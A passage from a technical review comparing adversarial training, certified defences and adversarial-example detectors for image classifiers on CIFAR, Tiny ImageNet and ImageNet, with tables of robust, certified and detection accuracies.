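| FGSM-SDI | 46.3%, 46.3% | 23.3%, 23.2% | 15.4%, 12.5% |
| FGSM-PGI | 48.6%, 48.6% | 25.7%, 25.4% | 17.0%, 14.9% |
| LAS-AWP | 49.5%, 49.5% | 27.2%, 27.2% | 18.2%, 18.2% |

Across the 11 methods tested on all three datasets, the average drop was much larger on Tiny ImageNet (1.3 points) than on CIFAR-10 (0.2) or CIFAR-100 (0.1). A shortage of images per class can't fully explain this, because Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100 both have 500 per class. Tiny ImageNet's finer class distinctions or larger images may make memorising easier than learning something general.

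MART's 6.3-point drop in robust accuracy is unusual because its clean accuracy also fell. With FGSM-SDI and FGSM-PGI, clean accuracy rose by about two points while robust accuracy fell, so anyone tracking only clean accuracy would have missed the decline. Zhao and colleagues lowered the learning rate only for the last 10 of 110 epochs. Overfitting often begins after the learning rate is lowered, so a longer final phase might have produced larger drops on CIFAR too.

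Late overfitting could also explain part of the disagreement between papers in the main table. Wang and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best against ten-step PGD, as did You and Lee. Gonçalves and colleagues describe training for 100 epochs but don't mention selecting a checkpoint. Their PGD-trained ResNet-18 has the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy of the three papers' networks on every dataset, as would be expected if it had trained for too long.

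### Sudden collapse in single-step training

Single-step adversarial training can fail much faster, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy against PGD collapses within a few passes over the training data, while the network still appears robust to the single-step attack used in training.

Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, traces the collapse of single-step adversarial training to altered training images that fail to mislead the network. Training on these images distorts the class boundary, which makes the single-step attack fail on more images, and training on those distorts the boundary further. In one of Lin's runs with a perturbation limit of 16/255, the collapse came in the ninth pass through the training data. Lin also finds that the network learns shortcuts that work only against the training attack,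 and that perturbing the weights during training can disrupt these shortcuts.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the images that trigger the collapse. They sorted each batch of CIFAR-10 images into four groups by the network's confidence in the right answer, then doubled the perturbation budget to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training stayed stable when they did this to the highest-confidence group but tended to collapse with the lowest-confidence group, which consisted mostly of misclassified images.

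By that account, Tiny ImageNet should be especially prone to collapse, because its adversarially trained networks misclassify about half of the clean images. The published scores don't show this clearly. In You and Lee's tests, FGSM-CKPT, a single-step method that varies its step size, had a lower robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 (5.7%) than on Tiny ImageNet (9.1%) or CIFAR-10 (37.2%). You and Lee also kept the best copy of each network, which can hide a later collapse. To compare the datasets properly, researchers would need to report robust accuracy after every pass through the training data and repeat each run several times.

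Besides helping with collapse, weaker attacks on the hardest training images may improve accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues halved the attack budget for the least confident of 32 groups on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by 1.1 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.5. Wang and colleagues weakened the training attack on images that the network classifies correctly but can misclassify after a change of 0.8/255. This improved clean accuracy and left robust accuracy almost unchanged.

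Wang and colleagues' method RAAT combines the idea with a form of consistency training. Its gain in robust accuracy over PGD training was larger on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 with the wide network (1.3 versus 0.8 points), but smaller with ResNet-18 (0.8 versus 1.2 points). RAAT therefore did not consistently help more on Tiny ImageNet, where a larger benefit might be expected because more of the images are hard.

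The size of the perturbation budget has a clearer effect on single-step training. In You and Lee's CIFAR-10 tests, FGSM-RS trails PGD training by 0.6 points at 4/255, 5 points at 8/255 and almost 12 points at 16/255. Training with short attacks may therefore be less risky on ImageNet, where the budget is smaller. Singh and colleagues used only two attack steps in training, and Reznik and colleagues tested four classifiers trained with three. A training method with few attack steps that fails on Tiny ImageNet at 8/255 could still work on ImageNet at 4/255, so a fair test on Tiny ImageNet should include the smaller budget.

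## How certified defences compare across the datasets

Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, but certified accuracy does not. A certificate proves that no change to the image within the budget can alter the network's prediction, so a stronger attack cannot overturn it. Each certificate holds only for one image, one trained network and one budget, and a slightly larger change may still fool the network.

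The proof has to show that the true class $y$ keeps the highest score everywhere within the budget:

$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} \; \min_{j \neq y} \; \big[ f_y(x+\delta) - f_j(x+\delta) \big] > 0 .$$

An attack can miss a change that makes this margin negative. A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, instead calculates a lower bound on the margin. A positive bound completes the proof. The image may still be safe when the bound is negative, because the true minimum may be higher. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all networks.

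### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each colour value with the range of values the attacker can give it, then works out the range of every neuron, layer by layer. For a layer that computes $Wz + b$, let $\mu$ be the midpoints of the incoming ranges and $r$ their half-widths. The outgoing ranges have

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r .$$

Most of these networks then apply ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, and IBP applies it to both ends of each range.

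Take a network with two inputs, $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, and two neurons that give the class scores:

$$f_y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

On the clean input, the scores are 1.0 and 0.2, so the true class leads by 0.8. The table shows the IBP results for two L-infinity budgets.

| Budget | Range of $f_y$ | Range of $f_j$ | Lowest margin according to IBP | True lowest margin |
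|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0 to 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

IBP proves the input safe at 0.1 but not at 0.3, although no adversarial example exists at either budget. It combines the lowest $f_y$, which needs a small $x_1$, with the highest $f_j$, which needs a large $x_1$, even though the two cannot occur together.

A verifier can fix this by splitting the problem into two cases, a strategy called branch and bound. If the second neuron is active, the margin is $(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2$, which is at least 0.2. If it outputs zero, the margin is $f_y$, which is at least 0.4. Both bounds are positive, so the proof succeeds. Each neuron that could be active or zero can double the number of cases, so verifiers need a time limit.

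IBP's ranges are far too wide to prove anything about most ordinary networks. Certified training therefore lowers the worst-case loss that IBP calculates, which keeps the ranges narrow but also costs a lot of clean accuracy. A newer method, MTL-IBP, mixes this loss with that of PGD training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replace the PGD part with lessons from a teacher, a network that has already had adversarial training. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

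$$(1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x) \,\Vert\, P_{\text{student}}(x')\big) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}} .$$

The first term makes the student's class probabilities on an adversarial image $x'$ match the teacher's on the clean image. The second keeps the student's robustness provable. Lowering $\alpha$ raises clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. It also raises certified accuracy at first, but below a certain point the proofs start to fail and certified accuracy falls.

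### Why these certificates stop at Tiny ImageNet

Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes little computation, roughly one pass through the network for the midpoints of the intervals and one for their half-widths. Tighter bounds and case splitting take far more. The same convolutional network has about 12 times as many neurons on 224×224 images as on 64×64 images, and the verifier must compute bounds for each neuron and may have to split it into cases.

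Certification takes more work when there are more classes, because a proof has to cover a margin for every wrong class, or 199 per image on Tiny ImageNet. The usual evaluation sets require 90,000 margins for CIFAR-10, about 2 million for Tiny ImageNet and about 50 million for ImageNet. Bounds that take little compute settle many of them, but not all methods can take advantage of this during training. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) note in *CTBENCH*, a library for comparing certified training methods, that the original version of CROWN-IBP, which uses tighter bounds than IBP, could not scale to Tiny ImageNet's many classes. A later version bounds the overall loss instead of each class separately, which reduces the computation by a factor equal to the number of classes.

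Mao and colleagues mention a limit of 1,000 seconds per image for verification. If every image reached that limit, one machine would need 116 days for Tiny ImageNet's 10,000 validation images and about 19 months for ImageNet's 50,000. Most images should take much less time, but these running times help explain why research on deterministic L-infinity certificates often stops at Tiny ImageNet.

Both papers also use a smaller perturbation budget on Tiny ImageNet (1/255) than on CIFAR-10 (2/255 and 8/255). A certificate at 1/255 covers changes only an eighth as large as those usually used to test adversarial training.

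### What the L-infinity results show

All the networks in the table have the same seven-layer design, except that Mao and colleagues changed the stride on Tiny ImageNet to save computation. The AD-CERT rows come from Melis and colleagues and the others from Mao and colleagues. For networks trained with PGD or AD-CERT, "under attack" means AutoAttack. For IBP and MTL-IBP, it means PGD combined with an attack based on branch and bound, which is slightly stronger than AutoAttack on such networks.

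| Dataset and budget | Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0 |
| | IBP | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.7% | 35.9% | about 0 |
| | IBP | 48.5% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |
| | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
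| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0 |
| | IBP | 26.8% | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| | MTL-IBP | 36.0% | 28.5% | 27.7% |
| | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

True robust accuracy lies between the values in the last two columns. The gap consists of images that the attack did not break and the verifier could not prove safe. For AD-CERT on Tiny ImageNet, that is 295 of the 10,000 images. Some may have adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed, while others may be safe but too hard to prove within the time limit.

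A small gap shows that the score is precise but doesn't show that the defence is good. IBP has almost no gap on Tiny ImageNet, but its robust accuracy is below 20%. AD-CERT is certainly more robust than IBP on these images, since its lower limit is 28.2%. Its advantage over MTL-IBP is uncertain because their ranges overlap.

The PGD-trained network is the hardest to rank because it survives AutoAttack on more Tiny ImageNet images than AD-CERT does, but almost none of that robustness has been proven. The certified figure of "about 0" is rough because it rests on ten images per network, and the verifier could not prove any of them safe in time. About two-thirds of the Tiny ImageNet images are misclassified either before or under AutoAttack, so only about three of the ten were likely to be provable.

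CC-DIST, which also learns from a teacher, ranks above or below AD-CERT depending on the score used. When Melis and colleagues trained it on Tiny ImageNet in the same setup as AD-CERT, it reached 32.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 23.6% certified accuracy, compared with 30.7% and 27.7% for AD-CERT. CC-DIST's own paper reports 27.9% certified accuracy, so the rerun may understate the method's performance. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning or a different teacher could narrow the gap.

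The budget also affects how closely the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 matches their ranking on Tiny ImageNet. For the six certified training methods in CTBench, the rank correlation between the two datasets is 0.77 when the CIFAR-10 budget is 2/255 and −0.03 when it is 8/255. Five of the six score within 0.3 points of one another at 8/255, so their order at that budget means little. SORTNET, a network designed for L-infinity robustness, is a clearer example. In Melis and colleagues' comparison, it ranks first on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 40.4% certified accuracy, but last on Tiny ImageNet, with 18.2%.

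### A safe radius from the Lipschitz constant

Lipschitz-bounded networks, which also featured in the experiment on ImageNet's class count, avoid the search over cases. Dividing each margin by its Lipschitz constant $L_{yj}$, the limit on how fast it can shrink, shows that no change shorter than

$$r = \min_{j \neq y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{L_{yj}}$$

can alter the prediction. Suppose a Labrador picture beats "golden retriever" by 0.6 with a constant of 2, and "school bus" by 1.0 with a constant of 5. The two distances are 0.3 and 0.2, so the safe L2 radius is 0.2. The picture would count towards certified accuracy at 36/255, or 0.14, the most common budget in this research.

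*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of the field, explains that a certificate takes a single pass through the network once the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Almost every standard network without attention layers has such a constant, but it is usually too large to be useful. The simplest bound on it is the product of the layers' constants. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, which shrinks a margin of 1 to a safe radius of about 0.001. Researchers therefore use layers with constants near 1, often built from orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances.

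Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), who also ran the class-count experiment, found another reason that bounds on a network's Lipschitz constant are loose in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*. A standard residual block adds its input to the output of a small network $g$, so its constant can be as high as one plus that of $g$. The true value is usually lower, because the two parts rarely point in the same direction. They made $g$ linear, so the whole block becomes one linear operation whose constant is easy to estimate closely. The resulting network, LiResNet, could certify all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in less than a minute. Several competing methods needed too much memory or time to train at 224 pixels.

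*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales to two billion parameters by updating orthogonal matrices directly and using simple shifts instead of convolutions to move information between neighbouring positions. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. The BRONet figures are as listed in the LipNeXt paper.

| Network | L2 radius | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
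|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 36/255 | 81.3 / 66.9 | 55.2 / 38.3 | 44.6 / 30.6 | 45.6 / 35.0 |
| LiResNet with generated images | 36/255 | 82.1 / 70.1 | 55.5 / 41.5 | 46.7 / 33.6 | – |
| BRONet | 36/255 | 81.6 / 70.6 | 54.3 / 40.2 | 41.2 / 29.0 | 49.3 / 37.6 |
| LipNeXt | 36/255 | 85.0 / 73.2 | 57.4 / 44.1 | 45.5 / 35.0 | 57.0 / 41.2 |
| LipNeXt | 72/255 | 85.0 / 58.8 | 57.4 / 31.9 | 45.5 / 25.9 | – |
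| LipNeXt | 108/255 | 85.0 / 43.3 | 57.4 / 22.2 | 45.5 / 18.0 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 | – | – | – | 41.0 / 22.4 |

The generated images came from diffusion models trained only on each dataset's own training images. Using these images raised certified accuracy by about 3 percentage points on all three small datasets. The relative gain was 5% on CIFAR-10, 8% on CIFAR-100 and 10% on Tiny ImageNet, which fits the view that scarce data matters more on the last two. A later version of LiResNet with generated images reached 37.0% certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet at 36/255, according to *LipShiFT* (2025), a paper on certifiable transformers.

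### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify almost any classifier because it uses only the classifier's predictions. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common prediction. If a share $p$ of the copies receive that prediction and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the prediction is safe within an L2 radius of about $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, or 0.64 for $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$. Since $p$ is an estimate, the certificate can be wrong, typically with a probability of 0.1%. Researchers usually test smoothing directly on ImageNet, so they have less need for Tiny ImageNet. Hu and colleagues note that smoothing has achieved higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than LiResNet. However, it takes about 100,000 passes per image, and most papers report results on only 500 of the 50,000 validation images. A score of 40% on 500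 images has a margin of error of more than 4 points. Smoothing is also much weaker against L-infinity changes. In Mao and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best smoothed network had 14.6% certified accuracy and MTL-IBP had 35.4%.

### Which comparisons the radii permit

A certificate at one budget also holds at every smaller budget in the same norm, so AD-CERT's certified accuracy of 65.1% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is a lower bound for 1/255. On Tiny ImageNet, AD-CERT reaches only 28.2% at 1/255, so that dataset is harder to certify with this method.

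Scores at the same L2 radius are harder to interpret. LiResNet and LipNeXt both have higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than on Tiny ImageNet at 36/255. But a perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by 0.65/255 on CIFAR, 0.32/255 on Tiny ImageNet and only 0.09/255 on ImageNet. The published results allow a fairer comparison at radii of 36/255 on CIFAR, 72/255 on Tiny ImageNet and 1 on ImageNet, which all correspond to about 0.65/255 per value. The table shows LipNeXt's results at these radii, including a test on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes.

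| Dataset | L2 radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 72/255 | 45.5% | 25.9% |
| ImageNet, 400 classes | 1 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Full ImageNet is harder than Tiny ImageNet on this scale, even though the full ImageNet network has about eight times as many parameters. The other four rows use networks of the same depth and width. Tiny ImageNet and the 400-class subset have almost identical scores, although the subset has twice as many classes. More photographs per class, sharper images or both must have made up for the subset's extra classes. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers trained the ImageNet networks specifically for a radius of 1, while the Tiny ImageNet network appears to be the one they tested at all three smaller radii.

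Class count could explain more of the drop from CIFAR-100 to Tiny ImageNet when the datasets are compared at the same L2 radius than when they are compared at the same change per value. At a radius of 36/255 on both, LipNeXt's certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet is 79% of its CIFAR-100 value, close to the 74% that remained when Hu and colleagues doubled the number of ImageNet classes from 100 to 200. At the same change per value, only 59% remains. Class count alone probably doesn't explain a drop that large, so the larger L2 radius used for the larger images likely matters too.

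On Tiny ImageNet, an L2 radius of 108/255 includes every L-infinity change of up to 0.97/255. LipNeXt's 18.0% at that radius therefore also holds for L-infinity changes of that size, which is almost the 1/255 budget at which AD-CERT certifies 28.2%. LipNeXt was trained for L2, so its actual L-infinity robustness may be higher. AD-CERT's result can't be usefully compared in L2, because an L-infinity certificate at 1/255 guarantees an L2 radius of only 1/255, since an L2 attacker may put the whole change into a single input value.

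*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), which introduced BRONet, shows that comparing certified accuracies across different norms can be misleading. On CIFAR-10, BRONet has 70.6% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255, twice the 35.3% that IBP reaches at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. But an attack at that L-infinity budget reduced BRONet's accuracy to 21.0%.

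The Lipschitz defences are also among the few tested on both Tiny ImageNet and full ImageNet. At 36/255, LipNeXt beats LiResNet and BRONet on all four datasets. Its ImageNet network is more than 20 times as large as theirs, but on Tiny ImageNet a 64-million-parameter version, smaller than the BRONet network, still leads with 32.0%. BRONet beats LiResNet on both CIFAR datasets and on ImageNet, but their order on Tiny ImageNet is less clear. BRONet's 29.0% there is below the 30.6% that Hu and colleagues measured for LiResNet, but above the 26.2% that the LipNeXt paper lists for it, a figure taken from the BRONet researchers.

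## Are adversarial images easier to detect at 64 by 64?

A detector only has to flag altered images so that the system can reject them or send them to a person for review. This is easier than robust classification, and a detector can be added to an already trained network.

Two studies seem to disagree on whether adversarial images are easier to detect at larger sizes. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) reports that most detectors caught fewer attacks on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Lorenz and colleagues shrank ImageNet to three sizes and found that several common attacks became easier to detect as image size increased. The two teams used different attacks, networks and detectors, which account for most of the disagreement.

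### Detection rate, false positives and area under the curve

The detection rate is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags, counting only images that fool the classifier. The false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, because a detector that flags every image has a detection rate of 100%.

Even a low false positive rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose attackers alter 10 of every 10,000 images, and a detector catches all 10 but also flags 5% of the clean ones. It raises about 510 alarms, of which about 500 are false.

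Most detectors give each image a suspicion score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) is the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a working system uses only one threshold, and two detectors with the same AUC can catch different shares of attacks at the same false positive rate.

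### Five kinds of detector

Kernel density detectors check whether an image resembles the training images of its predicted class. Write $\phi(x)$ for the values in the network's last hidden layer and $X_c$ for the training images of the predicted class $c$. The density is

$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_c|} \sum_{x_i \in X_c} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i) \rVert_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where the bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how close a training image must be to count. The version that Aldahdooh and colleagues tested adds an uncertainty score. It runs the image through the network many times, switching off different random units each time, and measures how much the predictions vary. A simple classifier, logistic regression, then combines the two scores.

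Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) looks at how an image's neighbours are spread around it. On a flat sheet, a circle with twice the radius contains four times as many points, while in a solid block, a ball with twice the radius contains eight times as many. The growth in the number of neighbours therefore reveals the local dimension. If $r_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from $k$ neighbours is

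$$\text{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Adversarial images tend to have higher values, probably because the attack pushes them away from the thin region that real images occupy.

Natural scene statistics need only the picture and not the network. Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021), in *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, subtract the local average $\mu$ from each pixel $I$ and divide by the local standard deviation $s$, plus a tiny constant $c$ to avoid dividing by zero:

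$$\hat{I}(i,j) = \frac{I(i,j) - \mu(i,j)}{s(i,j) + c}.$$

In a clean photograph, these values roughly follow a bell curve, which an attack distorts. The researchers describe each photograph with 18 numbers. Two give the shape of the curve, and the other 16 describe the products of neighbouring values in four directions. Using these numbers, a classifier learns to separate clean photographs from PGD examples.

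Feature squeezing compares the network's prediction on an image with its predictions on simplified copies, such as one with fewer colour levels and one with slight smoothing. With $p$ for the class probabilities and $q$ for a simplification, the score is

$$\max_q \lVert p(x) - p(q(x)) \rVert_1 .$$

A large score means that an alteration too small to matter to a person has changed the prediction. This method needs no adversarial examples for training, because the evaluator sets the threshold using only clean images, so that a chosen share of them, usually 5%, score above it.

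Lorenz and colleagues' detector uses Fourier spectra. It splits each colour channel into waves of different frequencies and directions and records the strength of each, which gives 12,288 values for a 64 by 64 picture. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, or a logistic regression then learns to recognise attacked images from these values. A second version applies the same method to the outputs of the network's inner layers.

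### Eight detectors on four datasets

Aldahdooh and colleagues tested the first four of these methods and four others. MagNet trains a network to reconstruct clean images and flags images it reconstructs poorly. Deep neural rejection (DNR) attaches extra classifiers to the defended network's last layers and flags images on which they have low confidence. SFAD, their own method, combines confidence, uncertainty and disagreement between classifiers. NIC learns how each layer responds to clean images and flags images that produce unusual responses.

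The attacked networks differed a lot between datasets. Small convolutional networks reached 98.7% clean accuracy on MNIST, 95.0% on SVHN (photographed house numbers) and 89.1% on CIFAR-10. The Tiny ImageNet network, a much larger DenseNet-201 pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, reached 65%.

The table gives average detection rates, then false positive rates, in percent, for white-box attacks. The MNIST and SVHN figures cover every such attack the researchers ran on those datasets. The CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet figures are averages over the 13 attacks they ran with the same settings on both datasets, so only these two columns are directly comparable.

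| Detector | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with uncertainty | 53.0 / 2.3 | 48.7 / 8.6 | 56.5 / 4.2 | 29.4 / 2.2 |
| LID | 76.1 / 1.2 | 58.5 / 10.8 | 75.6 / 8.8 | 42.5 / 6.7 |
| Natural scene statistics | 77.2 / 0.0 | 54.2 / 0.5 | 56.4 / 6.6 | 46.6 / 21.9 |
| Feature squeezing | 94.6 / 5.3 | 35.1 / 5.1 | 36.2 / 5.1 | 26.6 / 5.3 |
| MagNet | 78.7 / 0.2 | 40.4 / 0.5 | 6.1 / 0.8 | 1.3 / 0.9 |
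| DNR | 67.2 / 10.0 | 34.5 / 10.0 | 26.2 / 10.0 | – |
| SFAD | 90.0 / 10.8 | 49.8 / 11.0 | 52.5 / 10.9 | 39.8 / 16.4 |
| NIC | 99.8 / 10.1 | 85.7 / 10.0 | 79.7 / 10.1 | 100 / 10.1 |

Six of the seven detectors that the researchers ran on both datasets caught fewer attacks on Tiny ImageNet. The researchers did not run DNR on Tiny ImageNet because training its classifiers would have taken too much computation.

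The detector based on scene statistics also raised more than three times as many false alarms on Tiny ImageNet. If false alarms were equally likely for correctly and wrongly classified images, they would cut the share of clean images that get a correct answer from 65% to about 51%. Against PGD with an L1 budget of 15 (a limit on the total size of the pixel changes), the detector flagged 19.7% of attacked images and 21.8% of clean ones, which is no better than flagging images at random.

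Some detectors flagged attacked Tiny ImageNet images less often than clean ones. Against PGD at an L-infinity budget of 16/255, SFAD flagged 5.9% of attacked images and 16.4% of clean ones, while feature squeezing flagged 2.0% of attacked images and 5.3% of clean ones. A strong attack can make the network more confident in the wrong class than it is in its prediction for a typical clean photograph.

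The results were more mixed when the attacker had no access to the network's gradients. The next table covers four black-box attacks (Square Attack, HopSkipJump, rotating and shifting the picture, and changing a few pixels) and 11 attacks made on a substitute network and transferred to the target. The detectors that learn only from clean images and the scene-statistics detector had about the same false positive rates as before.

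| Detector | CIFAR-10, black-box | Tiny ImageNet, black-box | CIFAR-10, transferred | Tiny ImageNet, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with uncertainty | 33.5% | 11.8% | 19.3% | 9.9% |
| LID | 88.8% | 40.8% | 25.6% | 12.9% |
| Natural scene statistics | 22.8% | 43.1% | 57.0% | 59.6% |
| Feature squeezing | 47.9% | 27.8% | 43.1% | 26.4% |
| MagNet | 24.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
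| SFAD | 93.0% | 73.9% | 54.0% | 65.3% |
| NIC | 58.2% | 100% | – | – |

SFAD detected more transferred attacks on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, though at a higher false positive rate. Kernel density and LID did worse on Tiny ImageNet in every setting.

### Why density and distance methods do badly there

Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute the poor detection results partly to their kernel density bandwidth of 0.26, which did not suit Tiny ImageNet. The uncertainty score was also little help, because the network was often less uncertain about adversarial images than about clean ones. For LID, they blame the high dimension of the data, noisy training images that blur the boundary between clean and adversarial images, and attacks that make only very small changes.

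High dimension may not be the only cause. These detectors measure distances between the network's activations rather than between pixels, so switching from a small network to DenseNet-201 may have mattered as much as switching from 32 to 64 pixels. Scarce data may also have contributed, since each class density on Tiny ImageNet is estimated from at most a tenth as many training images as on CIFAR-10.

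Part of the poor result comes from how the researchers trained the detectors. In 5 of the 13 white-box tests on Tiny ImageNet, the kernel density detector caught no attacks and raised no false alarms, and the same happened to LID in 4 tests, because the logistic regression classified every image as clean. Its training data included both clean images and copies with random noise under the label "clean", so adversarial images were probably the minority. If so, always predicting "clean" is the best guess when the scores barely separate the two groups. A lower threshold might have caught some attacks but raised false alarms, so a detection rate of zero does not prove that the scores contained no information.

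NIC's perfect result on Tiny ImageNet also deserves caution. NIC flagged every successful example from all 21 white-box and black-box attacks, from rotation to changes in a few pixels, but on CIFAR-10 it missed more than half of the FGSM examples at 8/255. NIC may suit DenseNet-201 unusually well, but a small difference in how the software prepared clean and attacked images could produce the same result. An independent test could rule out such a difference.

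The results for scene statistics conflict even more sharply. Kherchouche and colleagues report that their detector caught 100% of FGSM and PGD examples and 98% of Carlini-Wagner examples on Tiny ImageNet, with 2.3% false positives. In the comparison by Aldahdooh and colleagues, the same kind of detector caught 83.7% of FGSM examples at 8/255, 58.2% of PGD examples and 32.4% of Carlini-Wagner examples, with 21.8% false positives. Fezza and Hamidouche worked on both papers. Kherchouche and colleagues trained their detector on 1,000 PGD examples and 1,000 clean images, while the later comparison used PGD examples with six budgets, from about 8/255 to 128/255. The Carlini-Wagner settings may also differ. Neither paper isolates the cause, but the false positive rates differ by a factor of nine, so the detector needs an independent evaluation before anyone relies on it.

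### The same 1,000 classes at three sizes

Lorenz and colleagues avoided many of these differences by keeping ImageNet's 1,000 classes and changing only the image size, to 32, 64 or 128 pixels. They used ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 networks and sampled 1,500 images for each attack. Clean accuracy still rose with resolution.

The table shows the share of attacked images that the image-based random forest missed, then the share of clean images it flagged. The paper does not list the second figure, but it can be calculated from the paper's F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms, if the test set had equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

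| Attack | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.3% / 21.3% | 0.0% / 16.0% | 0.0% / 15.3% |
| PGD | 11.7% / 36.0% | 4.3% / 36.0% | 2.7% / 17.0% |
| AutoAttack | 11.0% / 34.0% | 4.3% / 39.3% | 0.7% / 33.0% |
| DeepFool | 53.0% / 47.0% | 48.3% / 51.7% | 51.7% / 48.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 48.3% / 51.7% | 46.0% / 54.0% | 41.3% / 58.7% |

The detector missed far fewer AutoAttack images at 64 pixels than at 32, but it also flagged more clean ones, so the detection rate alone exaggerates the advantage of 64 pixels. Accuracy on clean and attacked images together rose only from 77.5% to 78.2%, then to 83.2% at 128 pixels. For PGD it rose more steadily, from 76.2% to 79.8% and then 90.2%.

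The detector could not identify DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner images at any size, flagging clean and attacked images equally often. Both attacks search for the smallest change that fools the network, while the other three use most or all of an 8/255 budget even when a much smaller change would work.

The version that uses the network's inner layers missed at most 0.3% of AutoAttack images at any size, so higher resolution could barely improve its detection of them. But it missed about half of the DeepFool images.

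The dataset mattered more than resolution. On CIFAR-10, the image-based detector caught every AutoAttack image and wrongly flagged about 8% of clean ones. Its accuracy was therefore about 96%, compared with 77.5% on ImageNet at the same size and 83.2% at 128 pixels. Shrunken ImageNet photographs may contain more fine detail than CIFAR-10 images, and fine detail can hide a perturbation.

Lorenz and colleagues also used face photographs, in which the network had to name one of four hair colours. The image-based detector missed 21.7% of AutoAttack images at 32 pixels, 5.7% at 64 and none at 128, and false alarms fell too. Detection can therefore improve with resolution when there are few classes as well as when there are many. (Another table in the paper gives 23.0% missed at 128 pixels for the usual budget and none for half that budget, probably because two rows are swapped.)

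### What a detectable attack still measures

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that, in benchmarks such as RobustBench, AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong because even a simple detector would stop it. They also conclude that results on small images do not generalise well.

To support the first point, they multiply the attack success rate by the share of successful attacks that the detector misses:

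$$\text{success under detection} = \text{attack success rate} \times \text{share missed}.$$

AutoAttack at 1/255 succeeds on 56.4% of CIFAR-10 images, and the image-based detector misses 26.3% of those, so the attack succeeds undetected on 14.9% of all images. This score doesn't count false alarms, so a detector that flagged every image would get a perfect 0%.

If AutoAttack finds a change within the perturbation budget that makes a classifier mislabel an image, the classifier is not robust on that image, even if a detector could easily spot the change. AutoAttack is therefore still suitable for benchmarking classifiers.

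A system that combines the two needs its own test. The attacker then has to find a change $\delta$ that meets three conditions:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon, \qquad f(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \text{and the detector accepts } x + \delta .$$

The detector may rule out many changes that would fool the classifier alone. To find out whether any remain, the evaluator has to search for changes that meet all three conditions at once. Showing that the detector stops AutoAttack isn't enough, because AutoAttack isn't designed to evade the detector.

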